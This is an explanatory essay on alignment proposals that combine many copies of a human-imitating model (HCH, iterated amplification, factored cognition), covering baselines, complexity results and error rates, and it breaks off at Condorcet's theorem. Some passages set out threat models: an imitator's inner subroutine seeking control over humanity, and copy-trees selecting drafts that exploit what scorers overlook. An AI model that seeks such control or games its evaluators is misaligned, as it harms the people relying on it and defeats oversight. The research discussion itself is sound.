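# Can compositions of human-imitating models outperform any single one?

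## What is being combined, and what it is compared with

A human model, or imitator, is a machine-learning model trained to answer questions as a given person, or people in general, would. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, try to get better results from such a model by running it many times. Each run, called a copy, has its own input and no memory of the other runs. A composition is a fixed arrangement of many copies that turns their outputs into one answer. Whether a composition does better than a single performer depends a good deal on which performer it is compared with.

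### Why start from a human model

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) base a safety argument on what people already roughly know about human behavior. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. A model that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any person and easy to tell apart from one, whereas a highly advanced imitator should imitate people well.

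Cohen and Hutter answer six objections to the argument. In most of them, a subroutine inside the imitator acquires aims of its own. In the version they trace to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicting a person really well requires choices about what to attend to, and those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the model that directs attention will seek control. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has never had a visible effect on anything outside the computation it belongs to. The simplest explanation that fits its past is that its actions affect only that computation, so it would have no reason to try to act on the world. This reply depends on a hard-to-check assumption about which explanations a learning system favours. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitation is probably safe.

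Imitating people keeps a model's conduct familiar but also limits its ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to believe a model trained purely to imitate would exceed the ability of the people it imitates. The paper proposes instead having a model predict what people might write under a stated condition, including people unlike any in its training data. Such a model could be somewhat more capable, but still no more capable than some conceivable human.

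*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which proposes a cautious agent that learns from a human mentor, takes a similar view of imitators: because an imitator aims to copy the mentor, it should mostly act as the mentor would. The cautious agent might outperform some mentors, but the paper supports this with informal arguments and a toy case, not a general proof, so safely outperforming the teacher is hard for methods other than imitation too.

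A copy can run much faster than the person it imitates, and there can be a great many copies. Compositions are attempts to turn these advantages into greater ability.

### Humans consulting HCH

The purest composition is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short reference entry by Pace, credits the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It starts with a person, Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult copies of his own, and so on with no last level. HCH is the whole arrangement, and its answer is the one given by the Hugh at the top.

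This process finishes if Hugh answers what he can by himself and asks his copies only questions that are in some definite sense smaller than the one he received. If he passes every question on unchanged, so does every copy, and the process never finishes. Without a rule that makes the questions smaller, the definition does not even determine what the answer is. For example, if Hugh repeats whatever answer the machine gives him, the definition allows either "yes" at every level or "no" at every level.

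*Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit that studied such schemes, describes a smaller version. You have 15 minutes and a computer, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but it runs so fast that you see its answer at once. If you use all 100 copies and each of them uses 100 more, there are 10,101 runs, counting yours, and a little over 2,500 hours of thought. That is more than a year of full-time work behind an answer you give within 15 minutes. Ought uses the term factored cognition for thinking split in this way into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done with little context.

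Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of a worker asked to calculate 351 × 5019. The worker gives 300 × 5019 to one copy of itself and 50 × 5019 to another, which return 1,505,700 and 250,950. It then has a third copy add these two results and 5019, and replies with the total, 1,761,669. With no limit on the number of calls, the same procedure is HCH.

Most questions cannot be divided this neatly. Suppose someone asks Hugh, "Does this 300-page report support its main conclusion?" and he has 15 minutes to answer, or three seconds a page. The report is about a city that began charging drivers to enter its centre, and it concludes that the charge cut traffic by a fifth. Hugh spends a few minutes on the summary and the table of contents and sees that the conclusion rests on five chapters of sixty pages each. He does not have time to read them, so he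 asks each of five copies one question. He asks one copy, "Does chapter 4 establish how much traffic entered the centre in the year after the charge began?"

A worker can pass on a chapter without copying it out. In Ought's taxonomy, workers can use pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of text, and a worker who receives a pointer can open it or pass it on unopened. This lets workers send a long document down the tree without any one of them having to read all of it.

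The copy with chapter 4 has 15 seconds a page, which is still too little to read it properly. He skims it, works out what the chapter's total depends on, and puts one question to each of eight copies of his own, such as "Do the monthly counts on page 190 add up to the annual figure on page 192?" and "Did the counting stations stay on the same streets all year?" At this second level, each copy has a few pages and one narrow point to check, which a person can do in 15 minutes. Seven find nothing wrong, but the eighth finds that a third of the stations moved to quieter streets in June. The chapter-4 copy then replies that the annual figure is probably too low. After reading five such replies, Hugh answers that the report does not support a fall of a fifth, although a smaller fall may well have happened.

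If the other chapters also need eight copies each, the whole task takes 46 runs and at most eleven and a half hours of work. Nobody has read the whole report, which is both the strength of the arrangement and the main worry about it. Suppose the stations had not moved, but chapter 2 counts every vehicle before the charge and chapter 4 counts only private cars after it. Each figure is correct in its own chapter, so every copy that checks one finds no fault, and Hugh answers "yes" even though the comparison is worthless.

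Ought describes this kind of failure generally. Every worker does its best with the context it sees, and no step looks like a mistake locally, but no one sees the whole problem. Ought suggests letting a worker open a record of the entire tree and ask further copies questions about it, but concedes that this may be hard for the same reason that solving any complex problem in small pieces is hard. Ordinary mistakes can also cause failure. A wrong answer from the second level passes upward unless the recipient is careful, and if Hugh asks the wrong five questions, good answers to them won't fix the result.

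Nobody can build HCH itself, because it requires perfect imitations and an infinitely deep tree. Real compositions have finite depth. In Ought's scheme, each worker has a budget of calls and decides how much of it a sub-question may use. Iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano proposed, is meant to approach HCH in stages.

### Three ways of combining copies

Hugh's copies split the task between them. Copies can also work on the whole question at once, or on one another's answers:

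- Splitting the task (decomposition): forty copies each check a different passage of the report, and others put the findings together.
- Repeating and voting: 46 copies each get the same summary, the same question and 15 minutes, and the majority's "yes" or "no" stands.
- Criticising and revising: one copy drafts a verdict, another acts as critic and looks for faults in it, and a third rewrites the draft.

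Splitting and voting address different problems. Splitting helps when a task is too big for one copy. Voting doesn't help with size, because every voter still has three seconds a page, but it can cancel errors that different copies make at random. This only works if the copies differ. Language models' answers usually vary from run to run, because the models pick each next word at random, according to the probabilities they assign. If the summary itself is misleading, it misleads most of the 46 together, and adding voters does not remove that shared error.

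Criticism is useful when a fault is easier to spot than to avoid. In the simplest form of revision in Ought's taxonomy, each worker in a chain receives the question, the previous draft and the number of turns left, then passes on a slightly better draft. The work can continue far beyond 15 minutes, as long as each worker can read and write the notes within the time allowed. In a more elaborate version, every question in the tree starts with the answer "I don't know". Later workers can return to any part of the tree, and each change marks the answers above it as out of date.

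Designers mix these methods. HCH's definition allows all of them. For example, Hugh can ask five copies the same question, or ask one copy to argue against another's reply.

### Four baselines

A claim that a composition is "better" means little unless it names its baseline, the single performer the composition is compared with. Four baselines matter here. The same 46 copies can beat one baseline and lose to another when a tester gives them many reports like the traffic report, some with counting stations that moved and some with chapters that count different vehicles.

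| Baseline | Who that is in the example | How the 46 copies might compare |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Hugh alone with 15 minutes | They win: Hugh never gets as far as the counting stations |
| One copy given the same total compute | One Hugh working for eleven and a half hours without a break | They may lose: he reads every page and notices that two chapters count different vehicles |
| The best person imitated | A traffic statistician, if the model learned from many people and she was one of them | They may lose: she checks what counts as a vehicle before anything else |
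| The best single model available | The strongest model anyone can run, however its developers trained it | Hard to say: it may take in all 300 pages at once |

Beating one call is the easiest of these tests, because the composition does up to 46 times as much work, which should help at least sometimes. Giving a single copy equal compute is a fairer test of the arrangement itself. At two minutes a page, one long-running copy reads the report in ten hours and has an hour and a half left to think, with everything it has read still in mind. A chain of 46 short runs that leave notes for one another doesn't count as a single copy, because it is already a composition. The comparison is less informative when a single copy cannot use the extra time because it loses track of the task or keeps repeating the same work.

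Comparing at equal compute also leaves out elapsed time. If the 46 copies worked in parallel, with each copy's timer paused while it waited for an answer, they would finish in about three quarters of an hour at human speed. Someone with a deadline might accept a few more mistakes to get the result sooner.

The relevant baseline for the cap is the best person imitated. An imitator trained on thousands of people may answer like a middling one, and a composition of its copies could beat that middling person but still fall short of the statistician. A fair comparison also has to state how long she gets. If the model imitates only Hugh, one copy with a very long run performs nearly the same as Hugh with a free week. If a composition beats what Hugh does in 15 minutes but not what he does in a free week, its arrangement has added nothing that more time would not have.

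Comparing a composition with the best single model available is more a practical test than a scientific one. A developer who already has a stronger model would have to give up capability to get more predictable behavior, and how much they would lose affects whether anyone will make that trade.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Most experiments on compositions use leading language models, which are imperfect stand-ins for a human model. Their training begins with imitation. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and at each point the model assigns probabilities to the next word. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, to make the word the writer actually used more probable, even if the writer was wrong.

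In reinforcement training, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person stating a preference, another model, or a program that compares the result with a known solution. In the earlier example of 351 × 5019, imitation favours whatever people tend to write down, including the forgotten carry, while reinforcement with a correct answer key favours 1,761,669, whether or not a person would have reached it the same way.

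Developers now use both imitation and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model, credits work on pre-training (the imitation stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. In the model's safety documentation, OpenAI attributes improvements in its behavior to changes in both the make-up of the pre-training data and the grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). It lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning among the contents, along with machine-generated text, so the model learns partly by imitating other models.

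According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (the stages after the initial training on text) and from extra computation when the model is used. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, with more data and computing power in the initial training. The newer "reasoning systems" write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

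This can distort an experiment on compositions in either direction. Reinforcement may have made each copy unusually good at dividing up a problem or checking a result, in which case a composition of faithful human models would do worse than the one tested. But a reasoning system already does some dividing and checking inside a single call, which makes one call a much stronger baseline than Hugh working for 15 minutes. A composition that adds little to such a system might still add a lot to Hugh.

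## Proposals for amplifying a human model, and the dispute over splitting up thought

Iterated amplification approaches HCH by improving a model in rounds. It starts with a model that can't answer anything, and in each round a person working with the current model provides the training signal for the next one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents it as a way to train models on tasks that no person can demonstrate or judge unaided, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large network.

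### Amplify, distil, repeat

Each round has two steps. In amplification, a person answers a question by putting several sub-questions to copies of the current model, reading each reply before choosing the next sub-question. In distillation, the developer trains the model to give the person's final answer directly from the original question. The next round uses copies of this improved model.

Suppose the person always asks five sub-questions and distillation works perfectly. In round one the model is useless, so the person works alone and the model learns to answer as that person would unaided. In round two the person consults five copies of this model, and the new model reproduces the work of six people. That number grows to 31 after the third round, 156 after the fourth, and about 2.4 million after the tenth. No round takes more than one person and five model calls per question. The tree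 of sub-questions is used only in training, so the finished model answers in a single call.

Amplification takes a lot of human time, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which sub-question the person will ask next and what the person will conclude from the replies. This model then takes the person's place in most of the amplification. They expect it to need much less data than a model that learns the whole task, because dividing up a task with help is easier than doing all of it without help.

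Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one of them, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after as many as 64 shuffles. A natural way to split the 64-shuffle question is to ask where the item is after 32 shuffles, then where an item in that position will be after 32 more. A model that can handle 32 shuffles can therefore supply the answers needed to train its successor to handle 64. The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, though with about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

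So the loop can be stable, and errors need not accumulate from round to round. But the experiments used a short program in place of a person, on problems chosen because a program can split them up. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

The loop resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches ahead from a position, finds a better move than its network would have picked alone, and trains the network to pick that move without searching. The rules of the game determine who won. Iterated amplification has no such outside score, so an answer counts as better only because the person preferred it after seeing the sub-answers.

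Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with an imaginary Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a ceiling. Training a new network to immediately produce the result of a long run, and then running the new network for longer, would reach the ceiling sooner but never pass it. Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but he thinks the answers people would eventually settle on are good enough.

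### The purely imitative form

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) isolates the version that relies on imitation alone. He writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and calls Amp the amplification operator. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). It would converge when M answers every question exactly as Amp(M) does. M would then behave like a person who can consult M, which is the definition of HCH. Reaching that point would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

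For many important applications, Christiano and colleagues expected to learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it, rather than rely on pure imitation. The argument that imitators are safe doesn't cover a model trained this way, because it may find answers that Hugh and his helpers would rate highly but would never have written.

Pure imitation also won't directly produce the best way to split a problem if nobody has thought of it. The copies would have to discover it by working together, so Hubinger says the method's usefulness depends on what HCH can do. He expects imitation of human language to be competitive for intellectual work such as general decision-making, but less so for fine motor control.

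### Follow-up messages and spare copies

In the simplest form of HCH, often called weak HCH, a copy answers one question and can't be consulted again. Strong HCH lets Hugh return to a copy he has already consulted. In Ought's version, each reply comes with a label for the copy's state at that moment. Hugh can use the label to send the copy another message, and the copy can see their earlier exchange when it replies. He can also return to an earlier state and continue the conversation differently from there, or give the labels of two copies to a third and ask it to have them debate.

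This would help with the mismatched vehicle counts in the traffic report. Hugh can ask the copies with chapters 2 and 4, "What exactly did your chapter count?" or ask one of them to question the other, though he still has to think of asking. Real people can't be saved and resumed, so Ought would give each follow-up to a new worker and rely on the written record to bring that worker up to date. A copy of a language model is easier to resume because its developer can feed the saved text back in.

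Larger trees also create more chances for error. If each of the 46 copies on the traffic report has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake that spoils the result, the chance that at least one makes such a mistake is about 37 percent. Ought concludes that a designer has to amplify reliability along with capability. Christiano's proposal, reliability amplification, uses redundancy, in which several copies do the same work and the arrangement combines their outputs so that one bad copy can't decide the result.

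If three copies attempt each of the 46 steps and the majority answer is used, a step fails only when at least two copies fail. If failures are independent, that happens in about 0.03 percent of steps, and the risk for the whole task drops to about 1.4 percent, with three times the computation. In iterated amplification, the vote can come before distillation, so that the next model learns the majority's answer and the extra runs do not multiply from one level of the tree to the next. A majority is easy to find among yes-or-no answers, but it is much less clear what a majority means for three different essays.

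### Many fast copies of one person

Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), which came before the safety argument he made with Hutter, suggests a simpler plan without the tree. The developer puts a group of cheerful, cooperative people in a house with a computer, shows them images, videos and audio files, records what they type, and trains a model to predict it. Once the model is good enough, the developer freezes it and runs a great many copies at much faster than human speed. Cohen wonders whether enough copies could stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

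These copies can still divide up work, but they decide how. Cohen imagines a flexible management hierarchy in which some copies allocate resources and change who reports to whom, whereas HCH has a fixed tree. He also argues that if the real person always sits at the top of HCH, the model gets no new human examples of the work done lower down, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a related requirement, which is that the designer must choose training questions that cover every sub-question that comes up.

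A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* doubted that faithful imitators could arrive in time. The commenter argued that a model that only has to win a game can ignore most human traits, while an imitator has to reproduce irrelevant quirks along with judgement, and its developer doesn't know which details are safe to drop. Cohen replied that an imitator needs to model people only in the situations it will encounter, and that any AI capable of taking over the world would also need to model human strategy. He conceded that machines reach human level on some tasks, such as chess, long before they can imitate a person.

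Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) develops the same idea. A scan of someone's brain that ran as a faster digital copy would probably care about the original and want much the same things. Nobody can make such a scan, so Wyeth would train a model to imitate the person from their behavior. He would also give the model recordings of the person's brain activity, which make their next action easier to predict. As training went on, the recordings would come from longer before each action, so that the model couldn't just read off a choice the person had already made. More computing power would then make the finished copy run faster, and at a hundred times human speed it would do a century of thinking in a year.

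Wyeth admits that his plan carries a large "alignment tax", the capability a developer gives up for safety. He guesses that human brains are inefficient and poorly suited to improving themselves quickly, so the copies would fall further behind other systems. The copies could narrow the gap by writing software tools whose workings they understand, but he doubts that this would be enough. One commenter imagined a competitor building minds from scratch that could hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for people. Wyeth hopes that regulation will hold such competitors back, or that the copies will learn to improve themselves safely.

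The plan faces a different difficulty from iterated amplification. Training an imitator takes many examples. A thousand recordings of one day's work take a thousand working days, and a thousand recordings of a month's work take about thirty times as long. Christiano therefore worked with people who think for a day or less, and needed a way to build long projects out of short ones. A fast copy that thinks for a century doesn't need such a method, but it has to stay faithful far beyond anything in its training data.

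A critic of an earlier, more elaborate proposal by Wyeth asked why it needed to be so elaborate. The critic argued that if Wyeth could imitate an adult named Joe, including how Joe learns, Wyeth could run a million Joes at a hundred times normal speed and set them to work. Wyeth answered that it may not be possible to imitate Joe faithfully over a thousand years, and that it isn't even clear what a correct imitation would be, since nobody has lived that long. He thought many copies working in parallel on shorter problems would still be powerful, but much less capable than easier methods.

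### The factored cognition hypothesis

The proposals that use short-lived copies depend on the factored cognition hypothesis. Ought would ideally like a guarantee that, roughly, for any task and any "achievable" quality of solution, some finite amount of computation would let a system of 15-minute workers solve the task at that quality.

The statement is very ambitious because it covers every task, but "finite" allows any amount of computation, even a scheme that needs more copies than there are atoms in the universe. A developer instead needs useful results on the tasks that matter, at a price that can compete with other AI. Christiano once said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a proposal.

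Other versions rest on weaker assumptions. Iterated amplification works as long as several copies of the model, coordinated by a person, do better than one copy alone for as many rounds as the developer needs. Hubinger assumes that people can always break a task they can't solve into easier ones. He adds that only the people who supply the training data need to be able to do this, and they may be highly trained. For overseeing AI, it might be enough for a large team of non-experts to match one expert.

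One argument for the hypothesis is that people already split up problems in everyday thinking. Someone multiplying 14 by 23 in their head finds 10 × 23 = 230 and 4 × 23 = 92, then adds them to get 322. Someone choosing a friend's birthday present asks what she enjoys, what she already owns, and what she has complained about lately. House-hunting is a more ambitious example. A buyer with unlimited time might compare 200 cities with 30 neighborhoods each, on 20 points such as safety and price. 120,000 clones of the buyer could check one point each, others could judge whole neighborhoods, and a knockout tournament between neighborhoods could pick the winner.

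The house example assumes much of what it should show, because the buyer knows from the start which 20 points matter. In the disputed cases, nobody knows what to ask until they are well into the problem.

### What a tree of clerks could compute

There is also a mathematical argument, from Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), that small contexts need not limit what a tree can do. It uses complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A problem is in P if some program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. It is in PSPACE if some program can solve it with memory that stays within such a limit, however long the program runs. EXP allows the time to grow exponentially. Each class contains the one before it, and researchers strongly suspect that PSPACE contains problems outside P.

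Hubinger models a person as any polynomial-time program, so plain imitation of a person solves only problems in P. HCH can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof has copies of the person simulate a program that solves the problem within that limit. The top copy writes down the program's starting state and asks a second copy how the run will end. The second copy carries out one step, writes down the new state and asks a third. This continues until the program stops with a "yes" or a "no", which the copies pass back up the chain. Each copy's job is small and mechanical, but the chain may be astronomically long.

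In this proof, each copy has to write out the program's entire memory, which limits the result to PSPACE. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), avoids this limit by asking narrower questions, such as which symbol is at a given position in memory after a given number of steps. Even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred binary digits to write, so a short question can refer to an exponentially long run. In strong HCH, copies can also pass along pointers without opening them. Each copy then needs to see only the part of memory where the next step happens, and the tree can solve any problem that some program is guaranteed to solve.

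The result depends on strong idealisations. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes that the person never makes a mistake on any problem in P, however large, and that training produces an optimal model. A commenter pointed out that if physical machines can solve only problems in P, none of them can behave like the ideal tree, and safety arguments about the ideal tree would not apply to the machines people build. Another replied that it is still worth knowing how an optimal model would behave, as long as no one takes the person in the proof literally. Real people can solve small cases of very hard problems, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P.

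The main difficulty in applying the proof to the dispute about thought is that somebody has to supply the program. The copies in the proof only follow instructions, and they succeed because there are enough of them to carry out every step. If nobody knows how to prove a theorem, a person can tell the tree to check every possible proof up to a certain length, and a large enough tree will find one. However, the amount of computation needed for this brute-force search grows far too quickly for it to be useful. The proof therefore removes one reason to think that splitting must fail, namely that no copy sees much at once, but it does not show whether people can find efficient ways of splitting.

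### Insight that comes whole

The best-known counterexample is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. *Intuition*, an essay on factored cognition, quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah on how Ramanujan solved hard problems immediately. When asked for his method, Ramanujan said he had felt that the answer should be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then had it. None of this seems like something he could have handed to a helper. Hubinger likewise warns that imitative amplification won't be competitive if hard problems need flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce.

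*Intuition* denies that such flashes are a special kind of thinking. People catch a ball or recall that eight fives are forty without seeing how their brains do it, but they speak of intuition only when they can't explain a result afterwards. On this view, all thought consists of steps whose inner workings are hidden. The essay calls these steps primitives and suggests that Ramanujan had some unusually large ones, as a chess master has large ones for judging positions.

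This makes insight less mysterious but leaves HCH with much the same difficulty. No one can delegate the inner workings of a primitive, so a tree has to use the primitives its person already has or develop new ones. New ones usually come from years of practice on many examples, and each copy is too short-lived for that. The obvious remedy is to imitate an expert. An imitator of Ramanujan would start with his primitives, and a tree of such imitators might do things he never had time for. It would be hard to extend such a tree to a field where even he would have had to develop a new feel for the subject.

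The distilled model may not fill this gap, because it learns from answers that the amplified group has produced and has none to learn from where the group failed to find one. It doesn't have to solve problems the way its teachers did, though, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it may learn to treat a problem as a whole. They count this as a strength, because dividing an interesting problem into independent pieces is often much less efficient. The model might learn to quickly reach answers that the group worked out laboriously, which would make the next round's helper much faster.

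### One long thought and many short ones

Another doubt is whether a tree of short thoughts amounts to one long thought. A person who works on a problem for years repeatedly asks a question, learns from the answer, and realizes they should have asked a different one. Hugh can do this only a few times in his 15 minutes, though each of his sub-questions gets an excellent answer, produced by a whole tree of short thoughts.

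Which of these counts for more depends on how much each answer helps Hugh. If every answer took him a fixed share of the way to the solution, say a tenth, ten questions would be enough for any problem, and there would be no limit to what HCH could solve. But a fixed share is hard to believe. The answer to one good question may nearly finish a school algebra exercise, while no single answer gets anyone a tenth of the way to proving that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

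Critics of HCH find it more plausible that each answer increases a person's understanding in proportion to what they already understand, because better understanding leads to better questions. Progress then compounds. If a copy has time for 20 questions and each answer increases its understanding by half, it ends up with about 3,300 times the understanding it started with. A person thinking alone might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, or 0.05 percent. They would reach the same point after about 16,200 questions and could then continue, whereas the copy would have run out of time. The numbers are invented, but on this model there is always some level of difficulty at which a short-lived copy fails even if all its helpers answer perfectly.

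Hugh might ask his helpers what to ask next. This works if choosing a good question is a smaller task than answering the original one. Anyone who has been stuck on a problem has reason to doubt that, because they were usually missing a way of looking at the problem that no list of well-defined sub-questions would have supplied. Christiano and colleagues hold that splitting a task with help is strictly easier than solving it alone. That may well be true, but Hugh might still be unable to do it in 15 minutes.

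A better reply is that Hugh does not have to stop at 20 questions. A chain of copies can alternate indefinitely, but its success then depends entirely on the notes they leave for one another.

Notes lose information because a copy that has spent its time on a problem has to put its feel for which approaches look promising into words that the next copy can absorb in a few minutes. Sub-questions lose information in both directions. Suppose the copy that checks the monthly counts on page 190 notices that the city repaired a bridge that spring. The repair might explain the whole fall in traffic, but the copy was asked only whether the counts add up, so it says yes and doesn't mention the repair.

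Strong HCH can repair part of this. Ought would also let a copy inspect the steps that led to its own question. A copy that doesn't know which unit of area would be most useful can look up why someone wanted the size of a football field. Similarly, the copy on page 190 could find out that the tree is meant to find out why traffic fell, and mention the bridge. But each copy has to spend some of its 15 minutes on this background, and the more background it needs, the less it gains from having a small task. A follow-up message also can't teach a skill that takes months to learn.

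### Inventing what no copy understands

Yudkowsky combined several of these worries in one challenge. He asked how a group of copies could invent Hessian-free optimization if each starts out knowing only arithmetic, is bright enough to grasp algebra by evening, and stops after one day. This older technique for training neural networks uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope changes, without writing out the enormous table of them. He picked it because it has no everyday analogy good enough for an engineer to work with, and someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to invent such an analogy.

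Yudkowsky grants that a group could succeed by acting as clerks for a program that understands calculus, but he argues that the understanding would then belong to the program, which somebody must have written. He sees no third possibility in which the copies remain limited to algebra and yet understand what they are doing. He was more hopeful about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but the proposal as he understood it began with agents less intelligent than an average person.

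Christiano replied that he expected amplification to do things that seemed harder to him than this, and that a doubter would best be convinced by running the experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he suggested finding simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. Both considered the disagreement technical. Ought later tested the question using people in place of the copies.

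The example is weaker against current human models. A model trained on the writings of thousands of people can already use calculus and doesn't have to rediscover it in a day. But there will always be ideas that nobody has written down, and with those such a model is in the same position as the algebra student. The challenge therefore mostly concerns how far a composition can go past the people it imitates, and has very little bearing on whether it can beat one of them when time is short.

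### Does a group of well-meaning copies stay well-meaning?

A composition might be very capable and still not serve its members' goals. Yudkowsky argues that people's good intentions affect the result only if they understand what they are doing. If a thousand kind people each carry out one step of a program that none of them understands, their kindness has no effect on what the program does. Letting them refuse steps wouldn't help, because none of them could tell which step to refuse. The clerks in Hubinger's proof are in this position.

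Christiano agrees that harmless parts can form a harmful system. He thinks the harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, where optimisation means searching for whatever scores highest on some measure. He would start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. Safety then depends on capability, specifically on whether copies can solve hard problems together without harmful optimisation.

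It is easy to select for misleading answers by accident. Suppose Hugh wants a convincing summary of the traffic report. He has 10,000 copies of himself write drafts, has other copies score them, and keeps the draft with the highest score. None of the copies intends to mislead anyone, but the winning draft may be the one that best exploits what the scorers overlook. Hubinger mentions a slower version of the problem, in which ideas spread through the tree because people readily pass them on. He thinks designers could guard against this by controlling what the people in the tree do, and that HCH's alignment depends heavily on who those people are and what strategy they follow.

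Ought's record of the tree lets a worker check whether any part of the computation searched through more than a million options, and the tree can reject an answer found that way. This rule makes the tree less capable, because blind clerical work and large searches are the surest ways for it to solve problems that its members can't. They are also the methods in which the members' good intentions have the least influence on the result.

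Fast copies of whole people avoid the problem of blind clerks, since each copy knows what it is working on. But in the replies to *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one reader expected a copy that lives much faster than its original to drift away from the original's values, as people do over decades. Wyeth answered that people mostly approve of how they have changed, and that he can't imagine wanting to kill his younger self. Another reader pointed out that some people are ruthless, and that a faithful copy of one of them would be ruthless too. Wyeth would start with more than ten carefully chosen people and count on the decent ones to band together against the others, much as people do now.

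## The mathematics of errors that multiply and errors that cancel

The failure rates calculated for the 46-copy tree, 37 percent without voting and 1.4 percent with it, assume that any mistake spoils the result and that copies make mistakes independently. In practice some mistakes are harmless, so a composition can be more reliable than these rates suggest. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes voting less useful and sometimes harmful.

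### Chains and trees

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a 10-step task succeeds 90 percent of the time, a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

Trees run into this sooner, because each new level multiplies the number of copies. Suppose every copy asks five sub-questions, as in the example of iterated amplification, and every copy is 99 percent reliable. A tree with 31 copies is right 73 percent of the time. Adding a level brings the tree to 156 copies and lowers its reliability to 21 percent, and adding another brings it to 781 copies and 0.04 percent. In *Odds Law*, a set of theorems about combining unreliable problem-solvers, Aksu (2026) proves that reliability falls this way in any branching tree whose copies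 are imperfect and go unchecked.

If three copies vote at each step and each errs independently with probability e, the majority is wrong when all three err (probability e³) or exactly two do (probability 3e²(1 − e)), for a total of 3e² − 2e³. For e = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so a chain of 100 steps succeeds 97 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent without voting.

A chain can do better or worse than pⁿ. If failures tend to occur in the same attempts, fewer attempts contain any failure, and in the extreme case, where all the steps fail together, the 100-step chain succeeds 99 percent of the time. Shared errors are therefore not a serious threat to a chain, though they are to a vote.

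### When a wrong step does no harm

The formula also requires what Aksu calls "no error masking", meaning that a wrong step always leads to a wrong result. Many tasks don't meet this condition. If a copy approves a faulty sum in the traffic report's appendix on bus timetables, Hugh still reaches the same conclusion. If only ten of the 100 steps affect the answer, the chain is right about 90 percent of the time without any voting.

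*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about language models writing a long text. It disputes the claim that long outputs must become unreliable because a 1 percent chance of error per token leaves only a 37 percent chance that 100 tokens are all correct. The paper argues that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest get easier to predict as the text accumulates. It therefore replaces pⁿ with a product of two terms, one for the k decisive tokens and one for the n − k others, which have an error rate close to zero. If k stops growing at some point, making the text longer after that does not make it less reliable.

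Arbuzov and colleagues call their argument a synthesis, not a derivation, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities together on one benchmark. The argument also applies only partly to a tree of copies. Most words in a paragraph are filler, but Hugh asks a sub-question because he thinks his answer depends on it, so a larger share of the tree's steps will be decisive.

Later steps can also repair earlier ones. Suppose each step spoils sound work with probability 0.01 and repairs spoiled work with probability 0.2. Over many steps, the probability that the work is spoiled settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 5 percent, and adding more steps doesn't raise it further. This favours arrangements in which copies return to old work, such as Ought's chain of revisers. In a tree whose answers travel upward only once, the copy that receives a wrong answer usually hasn't seen the pages it came from.

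### Condorcet's theorem

The jury theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, concerns a vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter picks the right answer with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches one as the jury grows. If p is below one half, a larger jury is less likely to be right, and the probability approaches zero, so the best jury is a single voter.

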